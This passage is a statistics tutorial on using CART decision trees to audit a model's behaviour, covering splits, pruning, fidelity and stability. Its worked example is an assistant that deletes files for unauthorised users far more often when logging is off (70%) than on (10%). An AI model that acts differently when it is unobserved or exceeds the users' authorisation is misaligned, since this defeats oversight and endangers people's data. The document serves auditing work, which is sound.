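A node with 50% "complied", 30% "refused" and 20% "asked first" has an impurity of 1 − (0.25 + 0.09 + 0.04) = 0.62. The impurity is zero when every case has the same class and reaches its maximum, 1 − 1/*K*, when *K* classes are equally common. For two classes, the formula simplifies to 2*p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the proportion in either class, and the maximum is 0.5.

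The gain from a split is the node's impurity minus the average impurity of the two new groups, with each group weighted by its share of the node's cases. Call the shares *w*_L and *w*_R (for left and right) and the compliance rates *p*_L and *p*_R. Then the gain is

2*p*(1 − *p*) − *w*_L × 2*p*_L(1 − *p*_L) − *w*_R × 2*p*_R(1 − *p*_R)

The node's own rate is the weighted average of the two groups' rates, *p* = *w*_L*p*_L + *w*_R*p*_R. When you multiply out the brackets, the terms without squares therefore cancel, which leaves

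2(*w*_L*p*_L² + *w*_R*p*_R² − *p*²)

Substituting for *p* and using *w*_L + *w*_R = 1 gives

**gain = 2 × *w*_L × *w*_R × (*p*_L − *p*_R)²**

The gain therefore depends only on how evenly the split divides the cases and how far apart the two rates are. The AISI experiment used some settings in only 5% of its runs. Such a setting would have to change the rate by 60 percentage points to produce the same gain as a factor that splits the runs evenly and changes the rate by 26 points.

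### The deletion example, split by split

The assistant complied in 520 of 800 cases, so the root has *p* = 0.65 and an impurity of 2 × 0.65 × 0.35 = 0.455. Each factor divides the cases in half, so *w*_L × *w*_R is 0.25 and the gain from splitting on a factor is half the squared difference between the two halves' compliance rates.

- **Authorisation:** the rates are 90% and 40%, so the gain is 0.5 × 0.5² = 0.125.
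- **Logging:** the rates are 80% and 50%, so the gain is 0.5 × 0.3² = 0.045.
- **Urgency:** both rates are 65%, so the gain is 0.

Authorisation has the largest gain and becomes the root split. The algorithm then starts again inside each group, with these results:

| Node | Cases | Compliance rate | Impurity | Gain from logging | Gain from urgency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Authorised | 400 | 90% | 0.18 | 0 | 0 |
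| Unauthorised | 400 | 40% | 0.48 | 0.18 | 0 |
| Unauthorised, logged | 200 | 10% | 0.18 | n/a | 0 |
| Unauthorised, unlogged | 200 | 70% | 0.42 | n/a | 0 |

Splitting on logging gains nothing among authorised users, so that node becomes a leaf. Among unauthorised users the rates are 10% and 70%, and the gain is 0.5 × 0.6² = 0.18, four times the gain from logging at the root. No further split gains anything, so growth stops with three leaves.

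The weighted impurity of the finished tree is 0.5 × 0.18 + 0.25 × 0.18 + 0.25 × 0.42 = 0.24. The first split reduced it from 0.455 to 0.33. The second reduced it by another 0.09, because it lowered the impurity of half of the cases by 0.18.

The query distribution affects this result. Suppose that 90% of the requests had come from unauthorised users, with the assistant behaving exactly as before. Authorisation would now gain only 2 × 0.9 × 0.1 × 0.5² = 0.045, because it divides the cases so unevenly. Logging would gain 0.146, because it would now affect nearly all the cases. It would become the root, and the tree would need an authorisation split on both branches, making four leaves instead of three. (The switch happens when unauthorised requests pass about 74% of the total.)

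### Error rate, entropy and squared error

Choosing splits by how much they reduce the number of wrong predictions can miss useful ones. At the root of the deletion tree, always predicting "complies" is wrong in 280 cases. After a split on logging, "complies" is still the best prediction for unlogged requests and ties with "refuses" for logged ones, so there are still 280 errors. By this measure, logging would look as useless as urgency. Therneau and Atkinson give a similar case, in which a node with 80% of its cases in one class splits into two groups, with 54% and 100% of their cases in that class. The error rate doesn't change, but the Gini gain would be about 0.10, from a starting impurity of 0.32.

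*Entropy*, −Σ *p*ₖ log *p*ₖ, is the main alternative to Gini. With logarithms to base 2, the root of the deletion tree has an entropy of 0.934. Splitting on authorisation reduces this by 0.214, on logging by 0.073 and on urgency by 0, which is the same order as with Gini. Logging is again the best split among unauthorised users, with a reduction of 0.296. Therneau and Atkinson report that with two classes the two measures nearly always choose the same split.

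With more classes, Gini and entropy can choose different splits when candidates are nearly tied. Therneau and Atkinson used both measures to predict the reliability of 85 cars on a five-class scale. At one node, Gini ranked a split that separated sporty cars from the rest slightly above one that separated compact and small cars, while entropy ranked the second split higher. The two full trees still had exactly the same groups of cars in their leaves. When two trees make their splits in a different order, it's worth comparing the leaves before concluding that their results differ.

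A regression tree chooses the split that most reduces squared error, which is based on the differences between the outcomes and the average of their group. For decisions coded as 1 and 0, the average squared difference in a node is *p*(1 − *p*), half the Gini impurity. Every gain is therefore half as large, so the two kinds of tree choose the same splits, though they can still end up very different after pruning.

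### Why a tree without limits fits noise

The gain formula contains a square, so the gain is never negative, and it is zero only when the two rates are identical, which real rates almost never are. Suppose the assistant complied with 183 of 200 urgent requests from authorised users and 177 of 200 non-urgent ones. An assistant that ignores urgency could easily produce these rates, 91.5% and 88.5%, by chance. But the gain is 0.5 × 0.03² = 0.00045, which is more than zero, so CART would split on urgency.

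You can work out how much gain to expect from chance alone. If a factor has no effect and it divides *n* independent decisions into groups of *n*_L and *n*_R, the expected squared difference between the groups' rates is *p*(1 − *p*)(1/*n*_L + 1/*n*_R). Putting this into the gain formula gives

expected gain from chance = 2*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*

The expected gain from splitting on a useless factor is the node's impurity divided by its number of cases. For the 400 authorised requests it is 0.18/400 = 0.00045, exactly the gain in the example above. In a node with 10 cases and the same compliance rate, it would be 40 times as large. Chance therefore has more influence on splits further down the tree, where the nodes are smaller. The algorithm also picks the best candidate, and the best of 12 useless factors will typically gain three to four times as much as a single one.

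With three yes/no factors, overfitting is limited because the tree can have at most eight leaves. With 12 such factors and 10,000 random queries, it could have up to about 3,700 leaves, most of them holding only two or three decisions. Such a tree would fit the training data closely but be useless as an explanation.

Therneau and Atkinson demonstrate overfitting with simulated readings from a faulty digital display. Seven lights form each digit, and each light is in the right state 90% of the time. They added 17 lights that go on and off at random, generated 200 readings, and grew a tree to identify the digit. The largest tree had 27 splits and used eight of the random lights. It misclassified 31 of the 200 readings it was fitted to. In cross-validation, which tests trees on readings left out of the fitting, 63 were misclassified.

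Stopping growth when the gain falls below some minimum is short-sighted, according to Penn State and *Building a decision tree*, part of a textbook on tree methods, because a weak split may lead to a strong one. If the deletion tree required a gain of at least 0.15 at each node, it would stop at the root, where the best split gains 0.125, and never reach the logging split, which gains 0.18. Pruning after the tree has grown avoids this problem, but it can't recover a pair of factors that the search missed because neither gained anything on its own.

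### Cost-complexity pruning

Pruning a branch means removing everything below a node, which turns the node into a leaf. A large tree has far too many possible prunings to compare one by one, so CART sets a price on size. For a tree *T* it calculates

*R*_α(*T*) = *R*(*T*) + α|*T*|

where *R*(*T*) measures how badly the tree fits the training data, |*T*| is the number of leaves, and α is the price of each leaf. For any α, the best tree is the one with the lowest total. If α is zero, extra leaves cost nothing and the largest tree is at least as good as any other. If α is large enough, only the root remains.

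In the 1984 version *R*(*T*) for a classification tree is the share of training cases that the tree misclassifies. The Python version uses the weighted impurity of the leaves instead. Measured in that way, the prunings of the three-leaf deletion tree compare as follows, with the lowest total for each α in bold:

| Tree | *R*(*T*) | Total at α = 0.05 | Total at α = 0.10 | Total at α = 0.15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
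| Authorisation and logging (3 leaves) | 0.240 | **0.390** | 0.540 | 0.690 |
| Authorisation only (2 leaves) | 0.330 | 0.430 | **0.530** | 0.630 |
| No splits (1 leaf) | 0.455 | 0.505 | 0.555 | **0.605** |

Nobody has to guess which values of α to try, because *weakest-link pruning* finds every value at which the best tree changes. For each node *t* that has a split, it calculates

α(*t*) = (*R*(*t*) − *R*(*T*ₜ)) / (|*T*ₜ| − 1)

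Here *R*(*t*) is the node's contribution to *R* if it becomes a leaf, *R*(*T*ₜ) is the contribution of the branch that starts there, and |*T*ₜ| is the number of leaves on that branch. The result is the improvement in fit per extra leaf. The procedure first cuts at the node with the lowest value, called the weakest link. It then recalculates the values for the smaller tree and repeats until only the root is left.

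Take the deletion tree with the accidental urgency split included, which gives it four leaves:

| Node to cut | *R*(*t*) | *R*(*T*ₜ) | Leaves on branch | α(*t*) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Authorised (split on urgency) | 0.0900 | 0.0898 | 2 | 0.0002 |
| Unauthorised (split on logging) | 0.2400 | 0.1500 | 2 | 0.0900 |
| Root (split on authorisation) | 0.4550 | 0.2398 | 4 | 0.0717 |

CART prunes the urgency split first because it is the weakest link. With three leaves left, the value of the authorisation split at the root rises to (0.455 − 0.24)/2 = 0.1075. The logging split is still at 0.09, so CART prunes it next. The authorisation split then has a value of 0.125 and is pruned last. Any α between 0.0002 and 0.09 therefore removes the noise split and keeps both real splits, though the range is rarely this wide in real data.

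Each tree in this sequence is a pruned version of the one before, so, as Penn State's lesson explains, the program can keep cutting the current tree without returning to the largest one. The cuts are often large at first. In the lesson's version of the display problem, the first three steps took the tree from 71 leaves to 63, then 58, then 40.

The choice of *R*(*T*) greatly affects the explanation. Suppose the assistant complied with 55% of logged, unauthorised requests instead of 10%. Every leaf would then predict "complies", so no split would reduce errors, and pruning on misclassification would reduce the tree to its root. The pruned tree would not show that the compliance rates in the original leaves were 90%, 70% and 55%.

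Therneau and Atkinson give an example from data on 146 men with prostate cancer, where the outcome was whether the disease had progressed after surgery. Among the 61 men with lower-grade tumours, one split separated 40 men, 2 of whom had progressed, from 21 men, 7 of whom had. The classification tree discards this split because it predicts "no progression" for both groups, while the regression tree can keep it because the progression rates differ (5% and 33%). Therneau and Atkinson suggest that the regression approach may be more sensible when the aim is to understand the data. A surrogate tree used as an explanation has that aim, so it's usually better to prune it on squared error or impurity than on misclassification.

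### Choosing α by cross-validation

Weakest-link pruning gives a short list of trees but doesn't show which one to use. The training data can't settle this, because the largest tree always fits them at least as well as the others. With a great deal of data you could compare the trees on a separate validation set. Otherwise, the usual method is tenfold cross-validation:

1. Grow and prune a tree on all the training cases, and note the values of α at which the best tree changes.
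2. Choose one typical α from each interval between these values. Software usually takes the square root of the product of the two ends.
3. Divide the training cases at random into ten groups.
4. Leave out one group, grow a new tree on the other nine, prune it at each typical α, and measure its errors on the group left out. Do this for each group in turn.
5. Combine the ten results to get one error estimate for each α.
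6. Choose an α from these estimates and prune the original tree with it.

In the deletion example, the typical value is √(0.000225 × 0.09), or about 0.0045, for the three-leaf tree and √(0.09 × 0.125), or about 0.106, for the two-leaf tree. The ten new trees may not look much like the original, but this doesn't matter because they are used only to choose a penalty per leaf. As with the test set, repeats of a prompt should stay together, and the test cases should not be used in the procedure.

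*Building a decision tree* grows and prunes a regression tree on 500 noisy points from a sine wave. The full tree has 154 splits, and pruning with cross-validation reduces it to 20. The tree that performed best on 500 new points had 18 splits, so cross-validation gave a close estimate of the best size.

The α with the lowest estimated error isn't always the best choice. The estimated error usually falls steeply as the tree grows, then stays nearly level over a range of sizes, and where the lowest point falls in that range depends largely on chance. The *one-standard-error rule* therefore selects the smallest tree whose estimated error is no higher than the lowest estimate plus that estimate's standard error.

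In the display experiment, the 27-split tree had the lowest cross-validated error, 63 cases out of 200, even though it used the random lights. The standard error was about 6.6 cases, so the limit, one standard error above the lowest error, was 69.6. The smallest tree under the limit had ten splits and 67 errors, and it used six of the seven real lights and none of the random ones. (Therneau and Atkinson write that it has nine splits, but the pruned tree they draw has ten.)

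The rule can also remove too many splits. It leaves the classification tree with none when applied to Therneau and Atkinson's results for the prostate data. The regression tree for the same patients keeps one split, on tumour grade, which separates a group with a 15% rate of progression from one with a 53% rate. When the aim is to find interactions, I would look at both the lowest-error tree and the tree the rule selects. Splits that appear only in the lowest-error tree are candidates for a new experiment.

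### Settings for a readable tree

An analyst can also control the tree's size by limiting its depth or setting a minimum number of cases per leaf. *Building a decision tree* recommends keeping these limits loose and letting cross-validation choose α. This is good advice for prediction, but the resulting tree may be too large to read, and each way of shrinking it leaves out different information.

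**Depth** is the largest number of questions on any path. A tree of depth 3 has at most eight leaves, and a tree of depth 6 has at most 64. scikit-learn's documentation suggests starting at 3 for a first look at the data, then going deeper. A tree limited to depth *d* can't show an interaction among more than *d* factors. With a depth of 1, the deletion tree would show 90% for authorised users and 40% for everyone else, and would leave out logging. Numeric factors can reduce the number of factors in an interaction further, because one path may need several thresholds for the same factor.

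A shallow tree can still do well. *What and Where in Identifying and Quantifying Conventions in Humans and AI* (2026) used CART to analyse the choices of human and AI players in a card game with hints. At one level it studied, a tree of depth 4, with at most 16 leaves, explained 57.1% of the variation being analysed. A scheme with 105 categories explained 57.0%, and five situations the researchers defined by hand explained 21.5%. At another level, a tree of the same depth explained only 6.9%, so a depth that works in one setting may not work in another.

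**Minimum leaf size** controls how reliable the reported rates are. The guide to the Python version suggests starting with 5 cases. That may be reasonable for prediction, but a rate of 70% measured on 5 cases has a standard error of about 20 percentage points, so a minimum of 100 is safer for an explanation. However, a higher minimum can merge rare combinations into larger groups. If only 60 of the 400 unauthorised requests had been unlogged, a minimum of 100 would rule out the logging split. The tree would show one leaf with a compliance rate of 19% and hide the 70% rate for unlogged requests. It is better to collect more cases of that kind than to lower the minimum until the rates are too unreliable to use.

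The penalty per leaf, α, keeps effects that are weak or apply to few cases out of the tree. In rpart, the analyst sets a rescaled version called cp, which defaults to 0.01. For a regression tree, this default means the program won't pursue a split unless it explains at least another 1% of the total variation in the outcome. The threshold doesn't depend on how strong the evidence is, and Therneau and Atkinson warn that the default sometimes prunes too much, particularly with large data sets.

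This could hide behaviour that matters in a safety test. Suppose there were 100,000 deletion requests, of which 1% were unauthorised and half of those were logged. The assistant might comply with about 350 of the 500 unlogged unauthorised requests and 50 of the 500 logged ones, a difference far too large to be chance. But the logging split would explain only 0.96% of the variation over all requests, so rpart would leave it out. The analyst could set cp much lower and prune the tree by cross-validation, or fit a separate tree to the unauthorised requests.

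If the cross-validated tree is still too big to present, the best option is to continue along the pruning sequence and report the information lost with each cut. For the deletion tree, the report could state that removing the logging split raises the weighted impurity from 0.24 to 0.33 and merges groups with rates of 10% and 70%. It also helps to keep the larger tree available, partly because pruning can create an apparent interaction by removing a split from one branch and leaving it on another.

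Balancing the classes before fitting doesn't suit surrogate trees, although it is common advice. scikit-learn recommends it so that the tree doesn't favour the more common class. If you gave the 520 compliant decisions the same total weight as the 280 refusals, the compliance rates in the three leaves would change from 90%, 70% and 10% to 83%, 56% and 6%, and would no longer describe how often the assistant complies. Reweighting can also move the splits. In Therneau and Atkinson's data on 81 children who had spinal surgery, raising the assumed share with a later deformity from 21% to 35% moved the first threshold from 8.5 to 12.5.

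## Checking that the tree matches the model and holds up on new data

A pruned tree may still describe the target model badly, or its structure may depend on the particular queries the analyst sent. The analyst can check for the first problem by measuring fidelity, which is how closely the surrogate tree's predictions match the target model's outputs on a stated set of cases. To check for the second, the analyst can measure stability, which is how much of the tree's structure stays the same when the analyst refits it to new or resampled data. A tree can have high fidelity and low stability, or the reverse.

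### Fidelity needs a baseline and a ceiling

For a classification tree, fidelity is the share of cases in which the tree predicts the decision that the model made. For numerical outputs, such as risk scores or compliance rates, the usual measure is

R² = 1 − Σ(*y* − *ŷ*)² / Σ(*y* − *ȳ*)²

where *y* is the model's output, *ŷ* is the tree's prediction and *ȳ* is the model's average output. An R² of 1 is a perfect match, and an R² of 0 is no better than predicting the average every time. Both measures should come from held-out queries.

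A fidelity of 85% means little until you know how well a trivial rule would do and how well the best possible rule would do. The deletion example gives these figures:

| Rule | Agreement with decisions | R² for single decisions | R² for compliance rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| No splits | 65% | 0 | 0 |
| Authorisation only (2 leaves) | 75% | 0.27 | 0.58 |
| Authorisation and logging (3 leaves) | 85% | 0.47 | 1.00 |

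Always predicting "complies" gives a baseline of 65% agreement with the assistant's decisions. No rule that uses only these factors can exceed 85%, because the decisions vary even among requests with the same combination of factors. If the assistant complies with a proportion *p* of those requests, predicting the same answer for all of them is right for either *p* or 1 − *p* of them. The larger of the two is 90% in six rows of the table of decisions and 70% in the other two. The average is 85%, which the three-leaf tree achieves.

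The same tree has an R² of 0.47 when compared with single decisions, but 1.00 when compared with the compliance rate for each combination. A report that gives an R² should therefore state which comparison it used.

You can estimate the ceiling for R² by sending each prompt twice. Two replies to the same prompt disagree with probability 2*p*(1 − *p*), which is the Gini impurity. Here it averages 24%. Half of that, 0.12, is the variation that no rule can predict. The total variation is 0.65 × 0.35 = 0.2275, so the ceiling is 1 − 0.12/0.2275, or 0.47. If the wording of the prompts also affects the replies, this ceiling is higher than the factors alone can reach, and the gap measures how much predictable variation the factors miss.

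The assistant agrees with itself only 76% of the time, which is less often than the tree agrees with it. This happens because the tree always gives the more common answer, while the assistant sometimes gives the less common one.

A fidelity estimate also has sampling error. If a fifth of the 800 decisions are in the test set, an agreement of 85% has a standard error of 2.8 percentage points, which is too large to distinguish a tree with 85% fidelity from one with 82%.

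Overall agreement depends mostly on the common cases. Suppose that 90% of requests came from authorised users. Always predicting "complies" would match 85% of the model's decisions, the authorisation-only tree 87% and the three-leaf tree 89%. The logging split would add only two points, even though it would show that unauthorised requests succeed seven times as often without logging.

### Fidelity in each leaf

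The remedy is to report fidelity separately for every leaf. *REASONX* (State, Ruggieri and Turini, 2026) defines a leaf's fidelity as the estimated chance that the black box gives the same prediction as the leaf. In the deletion tree, it is 90% for authorised users, 90% for logged requests from unauthorised users, and 70% for unlogged ones, so someone who read the last leaf as a firm rule would be wrong about three in ten of the requests it covers.

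Nemecek, Pevny and Marecek (2023) argue in *Improving the Validity of Decision Trees as Explanations* that trees whose leaves differ greatly in accuracy can mislead people in this way. They studied trees trained on true answers rather than a model's outputs, but the argument applies to both. One of their trees predicts whether defendants will reoffend within two years. A leaf for people under 23 with up to three prior offences predicts that they will, but 40% of such people in the test data did not. On another data set, two trees had similar overall accuracy, but the least accurate leaf was right in 57.1% of test cases in one tree and 86.5% in the other.

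The better tree came from an optimiser that searches for the tree whose least accurate leaf is as accurate as possible. With trees of depth 4 and at least 50 cases per leaf, that leaf was on average about seven percentage points more accurate than the worst leaf of a CART tree. The optimiser was slow, taking up to eight hours per tree on eight processor cores.

This isn't always the right goal for a surrogate. In the deletion example, the optimiser would prefer this tree:

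```
Is logging on?
|-- no:  complies in 80% of 400 cases
|-- yes: Is the user authorised?
         |-- yes: complies in 90% of 200 cases
         |-- no:  complies in 10% of 200 cases
```

The alternative tree's worst leaf has a fidelity of 80%, compared with 70% in the original tree, and both trees have an overall agreement of 85%. But the alternative tree reaches 80% by merging authorised users, who succeed 90% of the time without logging, with unauthorised users, who succeed 70% of the time. The original tree's weaker leaf describes the assistant's inconsistent behaviour more accurately.

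Running each prompt several times shows why a leaf has mixed answers. If the same prompt gets different answers, the model is inconsistent there, and another split won't help. If each prompt gets the same answer every time but the answers differ between prompts, the leaf needs another split, possibly on a factor that isn't in the table.

### Fidelity on other inputs

Fidelity can fall sharply on inputs unlike the test cases. The logs of the company mentioned earlier contain no unauthorised requests with logging off. A tree fitted to those logs splits only on authorisation and agrees with 90% of the held-out decisions, the highest agreement possible on those logs. Its agreement falls to 75% on the even mix of all eight combinations, and to 30% on unauthorised requests with logging off. Holding out more of the logs for testing wouldn't reveal these drops.

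*Faithful to What?* (Eshbaugh, 2025) measured such a fall in fidelity using a linear surrogate, rather than a tree, for a neural network that predicts house prices in California. Eshbaugh trained the network on the middle 80% of homes by income, then tested how well the surrogate matched it in that group and in the lowest and highest tenths. The R² between surrogate and network was about 0.65 in the middle group and the highest tenth, but 0.29 in the lowest tenth.

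Eshbaugh's explanation is that the network is much less linear for low-income homes. That may be right, but R² can also fall when the model's outputs vary less within a group, because errors of the same size then lower it more. Among authorised users in the deletion example, the tree's R² for single decisions is zero even though the 90% rate it gives is exactly right. For a small group, it's safer to report the size of the errors alongside R².

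### A faithful surrogate can be wrong about the world

The same experiments show why fidelity and accuracy should be reported separately. The surrogate predicted prices better than the network did in the highest-income tenth and much worse in the middle group, even though its fidelity to the network was about the same in both.

On a data set of medical insurance costs, a linear surrogate had a fidelity of 0.92 to a network that predicted real costs with an R² of 0.87. Despite this high fidelity, the surrogate predicted real costs less accurately (R² of 0.67) than an ordinary linear regression trained directly on them (R² of 0.78).

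The gap between the two linear models is suspiciously large. If both were the best linear fits to the same data, most of the network's remaining error would be a linear function of its inputs, and a linear correction would raise its R² from 0.87 to about 0.98. Good training usually removes such simple error, so part of the gap may come from how Eshbaugh fitted or tested the surrogate.

Whatever the exact size of the gap, a tree's high fidelity is not evidence that the model's decisions are good, because a surrogate is supposed to copy the model's mistakes too.

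### Matching predictions with different factors

Mairhöfer, Krause and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Random Forests*, tested whether a surrogate that matches a model's outputs also uses the same factors. They chose random forests because they predict well on tabular data. A forest's splits can also be inspected, which makes the test possible. They compared 12 ways of summarising a forest on 11 simulations, each repeated 100 times, and on 67 benchmark data sets with tenfold cross-validation. Most of the trees had to have at least 10% of the training cases in each leaf, which limits those trees to ten leaves.

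No method was best at everything. On the 39 classification data sets, inTrees, which builds a short list of rules from the forest's own branches, matched the forest's predictions most closely on average. Conditional inference trees, which choose splits by statistical tests, came second, and CART surrogates came third. CART did best on the 13 largest data sets, which is encouraging for experiments that can generate thousands of queries. On 23 of the 28 regression data sets, trees with a linear model in each leaf (SLIM) came closest to the forest.

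The method that best matched the forest's predictions was often not the one that best matched its choice of factors. One method, which picks the forest's most typical tree and uses it unchanged, was the best at reproducing the choice of factors but matched the numerical predictions poorly. In one simulation, that tree had 671 splits and used all 92 irrelevant factors. In another, where the answer depended on a combination of two factors, the method with the best predictions used rather different factors from the forest. Mairhöfer and colleagues conclude that close predictions don't justify reading a surrogate's decisions as the forest's own, and that such a surrogate can easily mislead its users.

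Their main results are ranks, so the winner may have won by very little. They also left their CART trees unpruned and mostly kept default settings, so better tuning might change the ranking.

A surrogate can also be compared with a tree trained on the true answers instead of the model's output. Mairhöfer and colleagues included such a tree, and in the simulation of a faulty digital display with extra random lights, it matched the forest's answers better than the CART surrogate did. A surrogate may therefore score well simply because the model is good at its task and the task is easy to describe. For the deletion assistant, the equivalent baseline is the company's policy of deleting files only for authorised users. This policy agrees with 75% of the assistant's decisions, and the surrogate improves on that by ten points.

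### Why the first split can change

High fidelity doesn't make the structure of the tree reliable. Suppose the deletion experiment had another factor, whether the files have a backup. Authorisation raises the compliance rate by 50 percentage points, and a backup raises it by 48. With 400 cases on each side, each measured effect has a standard error of about 3 points. If the errors are independent, the difference between the effects has a standard error of about 4 points, twice the true difference. In about one experiment in three, the backup will have the larger measured effect, so CART will put it at the root.

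All the later splits may then change too, because the algorithm is splitting different groups. The two trees would lead readers to different conclusions about the same assistant, either that its decisions depend first on who is asking or that they depend first on whether the files are recoverable.

The two largest effects in the original example, 50 and 30 points, differ by nearly five standard errors, so authorisation would almost always be the root. The number of queries matters mainly in relation to the gap between the best two splits.

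### Refitting the tree to resampled data

The *bootstrap* estimates how much a result depends on the luck of the sample by drawing new samples from the data itself. For a surrogate tree it can work like this:

1. Draw prompts at random from the training set, with replacement, until the new sample has as many prompts as the original. Keep all the replies to a prompt together.
2. Grow and prune a new tree with the same settings, including the cross-validation. Put all copies of a prompt in the same cross-validation group.
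3. Record the factor at the root, every pair of factors that appear on the same path, and the threshold of each numeric split.
4. Repeat this at least 200 times and count how often each result occurs.
5. Run all the trees on one fixed set of cases and measure how often their predictions agree.

Step 2 matters because a bootstrap sample leaves out about 37% of the prompts and repeats many others. If copies of the same prompt were in both the fitting and testing groups, cross-validation would favour trees that are too large.

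The pairs of factors that appear on the same path are usually more informative than the factor at the root. Suppose authorisation is at the root in 68% of the trees and the backup in 32%, but the two appear on the same path in every tree. The order of the splits is then uncertain, but every tree uses both factors. A stable pair is still only a candidate for an interaction, and an interaction found in one audit of a language model may not replicate in another.

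A report should give a range for each threshold instead of a single value. If a tree splits on whether a request covers more than 60 files, but refitting it gives thresholds from 20 to 200, the data show only that the model treats large requests differently from small ones, and reporting the threshold as 60 would be falsely precise.

Trees with different splits can have equivalent leaves, so comparing the trees' predictions shows whether the instability matters in practice. If two trees disagree about many cases, at least one of them is wrong about the model.

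The bootstrap treats the original sample as if it were the whole population of queries, so if the backup happened to look stronger in that sample, it will also be the root of most of the refitted trees. The analyst of a surrogate tree can do better because the target model is still available. Running a second, independent batch of queries through the model tests both the tree's structure and its fidelity.

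### Factors with many possible splits

Factors with many categories and numeric factors with many thresholds have more chances than yes/no factors to look useful by luck. Mairhöfer and colleagues describe this bias as a known weakness of CART.

Suppose neither urgency nor the number of files has any effect. Urgency allows one split, and the number of files takes ten values, so it allows nine. If the chance gains from these ten splits were independent, the largest gain would come from the number of files nine times in ten. In practice the number of files still has an advantage, but a smaller one, because neighbouring thresholds divide the cases in nearly the same way. A column recording which of 30 wordings a prompt used would have a similar advantage over logging.

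Conditional inference trees, which Torsten Hothorn, Kurt Hornik and Achim Zeileis introduced in 2006, reduce this bias by choosing the factor before the threshold:

1. At each node, test whether each factor is associated with the model's output.
2. Adjust the resulting p-values for the number of factors tested. (A p-value is the chance of an association at least this strong if the factor had no effect.)
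3. If no adjusted p-value is small enough, stop and make the node a leaf.
4. Otherwise, pick the factor with the smallest p-value, and only then look for its best split.

A conditional inference tree tests each factor once, however many thresholds the factor has. These tests also remove much of the need for pruning. For example, the rates for urgent and non-urgent requests from authorised users, 91.5% and 88.5% with 200 cases each, differ only by chance. The difference is one standard error from zero and has a p-value of 0.32 even before the adjustment for multiple tests. CART would make this split and have to prune it later, whereas a conditional inference tree would stop before making it.

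A tree can still grow large when statistical significance is the stopping rule. With 100,000 queries, a difference of one percentage point can be significant, so the tree may add splits that are real but trivial. The tests also don't reliably determine which factor to split on when two have similarly strong effects. In the backup example, authorisation and the backup would both have tiny p-values, and chance would still determine which was smaller.

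### When one factor hides another

As Doyle warned, one of two correlated factors can disappear from the tree. For example, suppose a company has logs of 400 requests from unauthorised users, half with logging on and half with it off. The company also records whether maintenance was under way. In all but four requests, it was under way when logging was off and not when logging was on. The assistant responds only to logging, with the usual rates of 70% and 10%.

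The two factors divide 396 of the 400 requests identically, so the analyst can use only the other four to tell which factor matters. Suppose two of those were unlogged outside maintenance and two were logged during it. There is about a one in six chance that these four decisions leave the factors tied or make maintenance look better.

One factor hiding another is a bigger problem when both matter. After a split on logging, the unlogged branch has 198 requests made during maintenance and two made outside it. Even if maintenance changed the compliance rate by 60 points within that branch, splitting on it would gain only 2 × 0.99 × 0.01 × 0.6² = 0.007, because the groups are so uneven. Any sensible minimum leaf size would rule out the split anyway, so the tree would show no sign of maintenance's effect, even though it would be as large as logging's.

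A simple test for masking is to remove a factor from the table and refit the tree. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) do this in *Token Signatures of Code*, which compares code written by ten language models. They generated 440,000 programs and trained trees to tell two models' programs apart by how often certain words occur. Their trees are ordinary classifiers, not surrogates, but masking affects them in the same way. The researchers remove the most useful word, refit the tree and repeat. If accuracy drops to about 50%, the difference depended on that one word. If it barely changes, another word carried much the same information.

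In the original deletion experiment, where the factors are independent, removing logging lowers the tree's agreement from 85% to 75%, and no other factor takes its place. If maintenance tracked logging as closely as in the logs above, agreement would fall only to 84.7%, and maintenance would take logging's place in the tree. We could then conclude only that the assistant's decisions vary with logging, maintenance or both. Collecting more logs of the same kind would be a slow way to find out which, because the two factors differ in only one request in a hundred. A few hundred new prompts that set them independently would be enough to separate their effects.

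### Different trees that fit equally well

Even with independent factors and plenty of data, several trees may describe the model equally well. The statistician Leo Breiman called this the *Rashomon effect* in 2001, after a film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same event. Xin, Zhong and colleagues (2022), in *Exploring the Whole Rashomon Set of Sparse Decision Trees*, developed a program, TreeFARMS, that lists all the trees close to the best one. It gives each tree a score,

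score = error rate + λ × number of leaves

where λ is a penalty per leaf, as in cost-complexity pruning. The *Rashomon set* contains every tree whose score is at most (1 + ε) times the best score, for a tolerance ε that the analyst chooses.

For a surrogate, the error rate is the share of decisions on which the tree and the model disagree. In the deletion example, with λ = 0.01, the original three-leaf tree scores 0.15 + 0.03 = 0.18. The three-leaf tree that starts with logging gets the same score because it also agrees with the model on 85% of decisions. With a tolerance of 10%, the limit is 0.198, so eight four-leaf trees that score 0.19 also qualify. Five of the ten trees start with authorisation and five with logging.

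All ten trees use both factors, so that finding is secure, but the order of the splits is not. Eight of the ten are one of the two smaller trees with an extra split that doesn't change any prediction, so a large Rashomon set can be less worrying than it sounds.

Ten yes/no factors and a maximum depth of 4 allow more than 9 × 10²⁰ possible trees. TreeFARMS avoids checking them one by one by building trees in parts and dropping any part whose best possible score is already over the limit. The set of trees within the limit can still be enormous for real data. On data about reoffending, with λ = 0.005 and a tolerance of 15%, Xin and colleagues found about a trillion trees in the set.

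The TreeFARMS paper also tested whether simpler methods, including CART refitted to many subsets of the data, could find these trees. On one small benchmark, TreeFARMS found about 100 million trees in 46 seconds. The methods that refitted trees to subsets found about 20,000 different ones, and most trees from the simpler methods were not good enough to be in the set. If CART returns the same tree on every bootstrap sample, its choice is repeatable, but millions of other trees may fit just as well.

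To judge how much a factor matters, Xin and colleagues calculate its importance in every tree in the set of good trees and report the lowest and highest values. If the lowest value is high, every good tree relies heavily on the factor. In a survey about coupons for a bar, for example, how often people already went to bars was the most important factor in all the good trees. If the values range from almost zero to high, a single tree could make the factor look either unimportant or important.

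Xin and colleagues also link the Rashomon set to stability. They prove that if you delete *k* of *n* cases, the best tree for the remaining data is still in the original Rashomon set as long as the tolerance ε is at least 2*k*/(*n* × best score). For the deletion data, a tolerance of just over 11% is enough for this to hold when any eight of the 800 cases are removed.

TreeFARMS handles only classification and doesn't list the trees in order of quality. *SORTeD Rashomon Sets of Sparse Decision Trees* (2025) presents a later method that lists them in that order, so the analyst can stop at any point and keep the best ones found so far.

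Trees that tie on one measure may differ on another. The two three-leaf deletion trees have the same agreement, but the one that starts with authorisation has a weighted impurity of 0.24 and the other 0.25, because the second merges groups with compliance rates of 90% and 70%. Scoring the trees on rates instead of yes/no answers would rightly favour the first.

### Drawing enough queries to settle each split

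When a tree is unstable because two splits are nearly tied, the analyst can send more queries until the result is repeatable. Zhou, Zhou and Hooker (2018), in *Approximation Trees*, turned this into a procedure for each node:

1. Generate a batch of inputs that reach the node, and run the target model on them.
2. Find the split with the best Gini score.
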